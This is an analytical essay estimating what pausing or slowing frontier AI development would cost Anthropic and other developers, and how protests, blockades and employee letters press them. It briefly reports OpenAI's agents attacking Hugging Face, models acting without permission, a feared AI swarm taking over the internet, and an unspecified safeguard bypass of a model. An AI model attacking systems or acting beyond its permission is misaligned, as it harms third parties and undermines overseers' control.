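Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not publish a separate profit or loss for Google DeepMind. It reports part of the cost of developing general AI models among its corporate expenses, while the income from those models appears in the results for search, subscriptions and cloud computing. Outsiders cannot calculate DeepMind's revenue per hour, and the figure may not mean much, since a better Gemini model may increase revenue by keeping people on Google Search.

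DeepMind has the financial support of its parent company, Alphabet. In 2025 Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion in cash, more than Anthropic had raised before going public. Alphabet spent $91 billion on capital projects, mainly servers and data centers, and had $73 billion left. In February 2026 it planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, which would absorb most or all of a cash flow like that of 2025. Even so, Alphabet can pay for much of its AI work from its advertising business, which would continue if DeepMind stopped training new models.

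The developers' finances also overlap. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, so if Anthropic's growth slowed, Google could lose a customer as well as a rival to Gemini.

SpaceX acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. SpaceX raised about $86 billion in its public offering in June and was worth around $1.95 trillion in November. Most of that value can't safely be attributed to AI, because SpaceX also launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. But xAI can now draw on much more money than it could as a startup.

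Meta's position is more like Alphabet's. It had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising, and spent $72 billion on capital projects. A halt in Meta's AI research would not immediately stop people from using Instagram or advertisers from paying to reach them.

### Growth compared with the growth of protest

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, down from 144 percent growth the quarter before. OpenAI's revenue growth rose from 18 percent to nearly 50 percent after it introduced new models and cut prices. Amid this competition, price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan.

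At 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic's revenue doubles about every five and a half months. PauseAI UK has described its protests as doubling about every seven months, and the later marches of 2026 fell short of that pace. If both rates held for a year, protest attendance would grow 3.3-fold and Anthropic's revenue 4.6-fold, so attendance would shrink relative to revenue. Attendance would keep pace only if Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 35 percent a quarter.

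Anthropic has warned that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), and no company can grow at 47 percent a quarter for long. Four more quarters at that rate would take its revenue to about $79 billion a quarter, more than three-quarters of Alphabet's quarterly average in 2025. But Anthropic's October run rate was already 19 percent above its annualized third-quarter revenue, so growth had not slowed much by the time the company went public.

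## What slowing development would cost a developer

If Anthropic alone slowed its development of new models for three months, it might lose between $1 billion and $35 billion in profit over the following year. The range is wide because no frontier developer is known to have slowed its research for that long while its rivals carried on, so the estimate depends on assumptions about growth, customers and profit margins. If its rivals slowed too, Anthropic would probably lose much less.

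### What a developer loses and saves

The biggest loss would probably be sales growth. A developer that stops improving its models can still sell the ones it has, but it gives up the extra sales the next model would have brought.

A developer that slows down also has to keep paying for computers. Anthropic has $70 billion of contracted compute to pay for in the next 12 months. If a third of that capacity goes to developing new models (a guess), a three-month pause in development would leave nearly $6 billion of compute without its intended use. Rijo reports that Anthropic's short-term computing contracts turned the second quarter's $974 million operating profit into a loss in the third. During a pause, the company could use its research computers to serve customers and let some of those expensive contracts lapse. This would work less well over a year, because the contracted capacity keeps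 growing and customers may not want to use an aging model that much.

Some customers would leave for better models elsewhere. Anthropic's third quarter is limited evidence of how many. Mowshowitz attributes part of its slower growth to a period of weaker models, when people disliked several of its Claude Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's growth sped up in the same quarter. But OpenAI had also cut its prices, some customers objected to how Anthropic's Fable model retained their data, and demand may dip in summer. Anthropic still grew 47 percent that quarter, which suggests that a developer can fall slightly behind for a few months without losing most of its business.

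Adding a fall in market value to these losses would mostly count the same money twice, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect. Even so, a small disappointment can cost shareholders a lot. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's implied value fell by about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue. Four percent of its value at the end of its first day of trading would be $70 billion, about four times the quarter's revenue.

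Slowing development could help or hurt a developer's ability to recruit and keep staff. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models might leave. If 5 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees left and replacing each one cost $2 million, the total cost would be about $530 million. But caution can also attract people. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the people the company recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so.

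Slowing also saves money, because the company can put off training runs and may avoid an accident. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose that three months of extra safety work lowered the chance of a $200 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving would be $2 billion, but only if the company would otherwise have paid for all the damage. Courts may find it only partly at fault, a company can't pay out more than it has, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accordingly calls liability a vital tool that is not enough on its own.

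### A three-month delay at Anthropic

The example below starts from quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion and growth of 45 percent a quarter, figures that circulated before Anthropic amended its prospectus. The final figures of $17.0 billion and 47 percent would make the losses slightly larger.

Without a delay, Anthropic's revenue would reach $24.4 billion in the next quarter and $35.3 billion in the one after. If a delay kept revenue at $16.8 billion for one extra quarter, and it then grew as before but a quarter late, Anthropic would forgo $7.6 billion in the first quarter and $11.0 billion in the second. The gap would keep widening as the business grew, adding up to $57.5 billion over four quarters.

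For starting revenue *R*, quarterly growth *g*, and a share *s* of growth that depends on new models, the revenue forgone over four quarters is

*sR*[(1 + *g*)⁴ − 1].

At a more sustainable growth rate of 20 percent a quarter, the same delay would cost $18.0 billion in revenue over the year. Some growth does not depend on new models, because existing customers find more uses for current models and new customers sign up for them. If only half of growth depends on new models, the loss is half as large.

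The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the quarter, but applying that margin to the lost revenue assumes that costs would fall in proportion to sales. Most of the computing bill is fixed, so each dollar of lost sales would probably cost Anthropic much more than 11 cents. The last column assumes 50 cents, which allows for the extra computers that new sales would have needed.

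| Growth per quarter | Share of growth that depends on new models | Revenue forgone in four quarters | Lost profit at 11% | Lost profit at 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45% | All | $57.5 billion | $6.3 billion | $28.7 billion |
| 45% | Half | $28.7 billion | $3.2 billion | $14.4 billion |
| 20% | All | $18.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 20% | Half | $9.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $4.5 billion |

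If customers who provide a tenth of existing revenue also left during the delay, the highest estimate would rise from $28.7 billion to about $35 billion. In the example, Anthropic never catches up, but it might win back some of the lost sales if it used the three months to make its next model more reliable.

### The 19 days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described as the only way to comply. Its other models stayed on sale. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but it thought the method had exposed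 only minor, already known software flaws. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government later lifted the controls and that customers began to regain access on July 1.

There seems to be no public estimate of the revenue or customers lost to the withdrawal, but the loss was probably modest. Anthropic took in about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, equivalent to roughly $2.4 billion over the 19-day withdrawal, and most of that came from models it could still sell. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that the order came three days after the launch, so few customers can have depended on the new models yet. If the company lost a tenth of its sales during the withdrawal, the cost was about $240 million.

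The quarterly results don't show whether the withdrawal did damage. Revenue grew much faster in the quarter of the withdrawal than in the next one, when the models were back. There is no measured effect on valuation either, because Anthropic's shares did not yet trade publicly. Scientific American reported in June that a recent funding round had valued the company at close to $1 trillion, and by November it was worth $1.75 trillion. Investors evidently didn't think the withdrawal had done lasting harm, although such rapid growth could hide a loss of many billions.

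The episode tells us little about the cost of slower research. The withdrawn models already existed, so Anthropic could start selling them again as soon as the government allowed it. A company that delays research has no new model ready to sell, and its rivals keep whatever lead they have gained. Customers also knew that the government was responsible and had reason to expect the models back. They might be less patient with a company that had chosen to fall behind.

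### Why slowing together costs less

Suppose two equal developers would each lose $9 billion by slowing alone, including $6 billion in business that would go to the other. If both slow, neither takes the other's customers, and each loses only $3 billion.

Each company could do even better by cheating on a joint slowdown. If one slows and the other secretly continues, the company that continues gains $6 billion instead of losing $3 billion. Both may prefer a joint slowdown to an unrestrained race and still refuse to start one, because neither can be sure the other will keep its word. An agreement therefore needs some way to check what is happening inside each company.

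A joint slowdown could even raise profits if it let the companies spend less on scarce computers and researchers. Agreements between competitors to hold back their products draw antitrust scrutiny because they can raise profits, so the companies may need government permission.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes one way to organize such an agreement. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and the others, once notified, pause related work. They analyze the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In the voluntary version, public pressure keeps developers to their word. Protest could matter more here than in a dispute with a single company, because each developer would lose less by pausing and protesters would have a specific promise to enforce.

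### The pacing essays

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

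Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", the same reasoning as in the two-company example.

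*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's main rivals agreed with him within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that the details needed work. A few months earlier, someone quoted by Scientific American had predicted that Musk would never slow down, and Musk's post didn't commit him to doing so.

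Sam Altman of OpenAI was the most open about the drawbacks of slowing down. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him as saying that safety measures have "significant costs" and that pacing "will be well worth this cost". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had held back its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

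| Developer | Position of its leader in September | What the company has bound itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing | Embedded evaluators; since November, a training delay of at least six weeks and a trial 14-day wait before using new models for AI research |
| OpenAI | Agreed | Embedded evaluators |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Agreed | Nothing known |
| Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | Nothing known |
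| Meta | Opposed | Nothing known |

None of these executives appears to have credited protest. Amodei's two reasons were both about the technology, and he thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to learn much from. Protest may still have had an indirect effect. Berkowitz lists the unpopularity of data centers, public fear of AI and the approaching midterm elections among the pressures on the industry, and suggests that slowing voluntarily may have been its only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Protesters had worked on some of those issues, but so had journalists, politicians and the companies' own researchers, one of whom had just publicly resigned from Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack would have alarmed people even without the protests.

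The chief executives came close to endorsing the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race had demanded. But they endorsed only slower progress, a weaker commitment because nobody defined how slow.

#### Anthropic's position on acting alone

When Anthropic loosened its safety policy earlier in 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). The company kept to that view in its October prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but wanted the rest of the pacing plan to apply to the whole industry. He also reads recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan, since the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If Anthropic is right about that, limiting self-improvement at Anthropic alone would be one of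 the most damaging concessions anyone could ask of it.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to accept such a cost. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of others it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders also control 50.1 percent of the vote on most stockholder matters. Outside investors who disliked a slowdown could sell their shares but would struggle to overrule founders who ordered it.

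On November 30, five weeks after Anthropic filed the prospectus, Amodei announced that the company had chosen on its own to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular security incident or concern prompted the decision.

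People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of that post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If he is right about OpenAI, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest rival.

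Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. He expects the 14-day wait to matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

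#### The argument over a pause

In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be made safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe.

Lifland answers that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an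 international agreement is probably necessary.

Lifland's plan would cost a developer far more than any measure in Amodei's essays. It would cost less if governments imposed it on every company at once, as PauseAI hopes they will.

### Competition with China

If only American companies slowed down, they could still lose customers to Chinese rivals. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A joint three-month slowdown would use up a quarter to half of such a lead, and few customers would have reason to leave. A year's slowdown would use up all of it. The commercial cost would therefore probably rise slowly at first and then jump once Chinese models caught up, although some American businesses and government agencies would still avoid them.

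The political argument about China concerns national security, not a company's profits. Amodei wrote in September that slowing by more than the American lead would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others stressed the danger of letting adversaries catch up. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favor.

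Others think developers can be more cautious despite the danger. Lifland argues that an American pause would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Dearnaley suspects that Chinese companies are already falling behind because American companies have made it harder to use their models' answers to train copies.

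The threat from China gives a developer good reason to expect a long slowdown to be damaging, but weaker reason to refuse a short one. Nobody can yet test Lifland's claim that a pause would help bring China to an agreement, and a company that slowed down because of that claim would suffer the consequences if he is wrong.

### A range for each demand

The table gives rough estimates of how much profit each demand would cost Anthropic over one year. The low figures assume growth of 20 percent a quarter, half of it dependent on new models, and a margin of 11 percent. The high figures assume growth of 45 percent a quarter, all of it dependent on new models, and a margin of 50 percent. The estimates exclude any savings from avoided accidents.

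| Demand | Cost in the first year | Further assumptions |
|---|---:|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | $20 million to $0.7 billion | From 20 employees' time to 100 employees' time and a two-day delay, at $1 million per employee |
| Public support for a conditional pause | $0.1 billion to $2 billion | A 10 percent chance that a year's joint stop follows |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | $0.2 billion to $9 billion | Delays sales by two to four weeks |
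| Six-week delay in pretraining | $30 million to $13 billion | Delays sales by between two and a half days and six weeks |
| Three-month coordinated slowdown | $0.3 billion to $10 billion | A third of the cost of slowing alone, before any existing customers leave |
| Three-month unilateral slowdown | $1 billion to $35 billion | At the high end, a tenth of existing revenue leaves |
| One-year coordinated stop | $0.8 billion to $20 billion | A third of the cost of stopping alone, before any existing customers leave |
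| One-year unilateral stop | $2.5 billion to $67 billion | At the high end, a tenth of remaining revenue leaves each quarter |

The one-third figure for coordinated slowdowns is a guess based on the two-company example. It would be too low if customers moved to developers outside the agreement, such as Meta or Chinese companies.

The low end for a one-year unilateral stop is hard to believe. It assumes that Anthropic's sales would keep growing by 10 percent a quarter while its rivals got a full year ahead, at a time when AI is speeding up AI research.

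The high end may also be too low, because it covers only one year and most of the harm would come later. If every future profit arrived a year late and investors discounted profits at 10 percent a year, a company worth $1.75 trillion would lose about 9 percent of its value, or $159 billion. If it also permanently lost a quarter of its future business to rivals, the total loss would be about $557 billion. If developers coordinated a stop and their market shares stayed the same, shareholders would lose only the $159 billion, minus whatever the company saved by no longer racing its rivals.

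## Protest pressure on offices and staff

Protesters have tried both to block the entrances to frontier AI developers' offices and to win over the staff. Keeping 2,000 people out of an office for four hours might cost a developer a little over $1 million in lost work, about what Anthropic takes in every ten minutes. Losing 50 of its best researchers could cost it far more, partly because their absence would slow development.

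### Stop AI's blockades and the trial

Between October 2024 and February 2025, members of Stop AI repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Three of them chained themselves to the doors to keep employees from getting to work, according to Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*.

The blockade that led to a conviction took place on February 22, 2025. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group, locked a steel chain through the front door handles, and several people sat down in front. OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the police said the protest could continue if everyone moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

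The blockade took place on a Saturday, and KQED reported that the offices were closed, so the protesters probably kept out few employees, if any. The defendants still admitted that they had prevented business operations, because they wanted a public trial about the danger of AI more than an acquittal.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, was the first to stand trial. She hoped to use the necessity defense, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm, and to call Sam Altman as a witness, though a court had quashed an earlier subpoena for him. About 20 Stop AI members held a press conference on the morning her trial opened. Gazetteer SF, which published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, was the only news outlet to attend.

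The jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026. Her sentence was 14 days minus time served, or about a week in jail, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She began serving it on August 14 and seems to have been the first person to serve a jail sentence for an anti-AI protest. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for such a protest, but Reichstadter had been held without bond in the same county jail the previous December for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

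Her week in jail drew more attention than the opening of her trial. She spoke by phone from the jail for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, which brought her warning to a national audience but did not disrupt OpenAI's work any further.

### What a blockade costs

A rough formula for the cost of a blockade is

*N* × *w* × *h* × *s*

where *N* is the number of staff kept out, *w* is what each costs the company per hour, *h* is the number of hours, and *s* is the share of their work that they can't do elsewhere. Suppose a blockade keeps out 2,000 people who cost $300 an hour each. It lasts four hours, and they can do three-quarters of their work from home. The company loses $600,000, or about five minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

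Anthropic's actual staff cost about twice that much. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives an average of $107,000 per worker per month, or about $620 an hour at 520 working hours a quarter. OpenAI is private, so the table uses Anthropic's figure throughout. The value of *s* is a guess because there seems to be no public estimate. The last row roughly models the student occupation of OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026, assuming that 50 people work there. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the occupation lasted two hours.

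| Case | Staff | Cost per hour | Hours | Share of work lost | Total cost | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented example | 2,000 | $300 | 4 | 25% | $600,000 | 5 minutes |
| Same, at Anthropic's staff cost | 2,000 | $620 | 4 | 25% | $1.2 million | 10 minutes |
| All of Anthropic's employees | 5,300 | $620 | 4 | 25% | $3.3 million | 26 minutes |
| All employees for a full day, with no remote work | 5,300 | $620 | 8 | 100% | $26 million | 3.4 hours |
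| Washington occupation | 50 | $620 | 2 | 25% | $15,500 | 7 seconds |

Police arrested 13 people in Washington, so on these assumptions the students cost OpenAI about $1,200 in lost work per arrest.

Staff cost may understate the loss, since companies hire people whose work is worth more than their pay. Anthropic's revenue per employee was more than $6.6 million over twelve months, or about $3,200 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Using that figure instead of $620 would make the costs in the last four rows of the table about five times as large. But it would assume that sales stop when employees can't get to their desks, although the servers keep running elsewhere. Employees also make up some of the missed work in the evening or the next day.

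Repeated blockades would cost Anthropic more, but the law makes them difficult. If protesters could somehow blockade all of its staff for four hours on each of 250 working days, the company would lose about $820 million. This is a little over 1 percent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and less than the low estimate of $1 billion for the cost of slowing alone for three months. At three arrests a day, the campaign would lead to 750 arrests in a year, and the movement's dependable core is probably in the hundreds. Many of those arrested would face court orders like Reichstadter's and could go to jail for coming back. The company would also have time to arrange for staff to work elsewhere, so *s* would probably fall as the campaign went on.

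### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter also began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, which did not stop anyone from working. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and call for an end to its development. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei had not replied by then.

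Two men held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London the same month. Their demand was much smaller. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. They also ended their strike without getting what they asked for.

Under the blockade formula, both strikes had a disruption cost of zero. A hunger strike can only influence a company through shame or sympathy, and the strikers were few and not well known. A year later, Amodei and Hassabis favored slower progress, which is closer to the London demand than to Reichstadter's. The strikes may have made that idea more familiar to people inside the companies, but neither man appears to have credited the strikes.

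### Threats, attacks and security

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside after a reported threat. According to WIRED, police had received a 911 call about a man allegedly threatening to hurt people near the offices, and an internal message said a man from Stop AI had expressed interest in harming employees. The company told employees to take off their badges as they left and to avoid wearing its logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

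The authorities believed the threats came from Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI who had failed to appear in court that day. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group said it had expelled him, told the police about its concerns and alerted security staff at the major AI companies, although it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

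On April 10, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. But he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there.

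#### The cost of protection

Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Amodei in 2025, more than four times his salary (Lin 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). The company now brings in that much revenue in about 21 minutes. That spending came before the attack on Altman's home, and Lin reports that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026. If Anthropic's spending on Amodei's security rose as fast, it would reach about $19 million a year, or two and a half hours of revenue.

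Protest groups can't claim all of that as disruption cost, because a famous executive needs guards for many reasons. More importantly, the company would still need the guards after a concession, because even if PauseAI and Stop AI promised to end their own protests, they couldn't promise that a stranger on a chat server would leave an executive alone. In the earlier inequality, *q* is therefore close to zero for this kind of cost, so threats give a company a reason to spend more on security but almost no financial reason to slow down.

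#### The cost to the movement

The attack immediately took up the movement's time. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. By the time she landed, people were asking her about it.

Elmore's group had tried hard to avoid this sort of association. It makes volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, checks protest signs for anything that could suggest violence, and assigns someone to keep the sidewalk clear. Elmore says she threw out Stop AI's founders when they wanted to break the law. But the two groups have similar names and similar fears about AI, so a newspaper reader could easily confuse them.

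Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed both groups, argues that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made a similar criticism after the November lockdown. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against grouping people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members had become anxious about being linked to the attack, but that nonviolent organizing was now even more important because it gave people something else to do.

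The attack's damage to the movement's standing is hard to measure. Hundreds of people still marched in San Francisco that July, but the attack may have done more harm inside the companies. Employees who have had to hide their badges on the way home are probably less willing to talk to protesters outside the office, and they include the people protesters most need to persuade.

### Why a few researchers can matter more than a crowd

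If replacing an employee costs $2 million, as assumed earlier, one resignation would cost Anthropic as much as a blockade that kept 2,000 people out of their offices for more than six hours. Losing a leading researcher would probably cost more, because other people's work depends on what that person knows.

If 50 such people left, replacing them would cost $100 million at the same rate. If their absence also delayed the next model by a week, the developer would lose a further $77 million to $2.7 billion, based on the estimates for a three-month delay. This gives staff who refuse to build a model unusual leverage, because they can directly cause part of the slowdown that marchers ask for.

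Employees may also be easier to satisfy than a crowd with many grievances, because they can name a particular project or policy and the company can see whether they return to work after changing it. This makes *q* higher. Employees also know what is happening inside the company, which gives their warnings more weight with politicians and the press.

Their leverage has limits. A researcher who leaves for a rival speeds up the rival, and one who leaves the industry may make room for someone less cautious. The leverage also may not last long. The employees who signed an open letter in July 2026, discussed below, wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies do automate it, they will lose less when a researcher quits.

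#### Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023

Google gave way to its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees, roughly 5 percent of the workforce at Google's parent company, signed a letter against the work, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told employees that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

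The concession cost Google little, since early reports put the contract at about $9 million, even if the company hoped for much larger military contracts later. Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. The employees constrained Google for several years but did not stop the Pentagon from getting the technology.

OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. OpenAI could not have continued in anything like its existing form without those employees, so refusing them would have cost the company nearly all of its value.

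The revolt is poor evidence that staff would use this power to slow AI down. They used it to restore a chief executive who was expanding the business quickly, when many of them expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Some were surely loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had treated him. But staff can unite much more easily behind a demand that protects their shares than behind one that makes those shares worth less.

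### The letters and resignations of 2026

More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter in February 2026 supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). OpenAI took the Pentagon contract anyway. Platformer reported in March that OpenAI was negotiating again to add safeguards to the contract after its first attempt to reassure the public failed. By then employees, QuitGPT's protesters and a wider public had all objected, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed. Like Google's concession over Maven, extra safeguards would have been a small concession compared with slowing AI development.

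In a much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatures rose from 1,171 to 1,324 within a few days (Willison, 2026), not far short of the estimated 1,574 attendances in 2026 by people who protested mainly about extreme risk. Signing is easier than marching, however, especially when company leaders have also signed. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories.

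Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count of signatures made on the first day and compared with headcounts on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The overall share is close to that of the Maven letter. But the employees who opposed Maven wanted their own employer to give something up, while the signers in July wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown that might never come. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, which required them to give up almost nothing. Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording was necessary to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction,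 called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft about the danger.

This pressure has had modest results so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to employees' concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. The incidents might have led to the pauses even without those concerns. OpenAI's pause was either short or partial, since the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, nine days after Lazarus (2026) reported the pause in *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath*.

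Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned publicly on September 7. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of staying quiet.

Two senior colleagues backed parts of Coxon's account but did not resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees' concern increased with seniority. Five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a long essay calling for slower progress. The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei had already signed the July letter and may well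 have started the essay before the resignation.

No mass departure seems to have followed, which is the main weakness of the case for staff pressure. Hundreds of Anthropic's employees signed a statement that their chief executive also signed, but very few have quit.

### Whether protesters moved the staff

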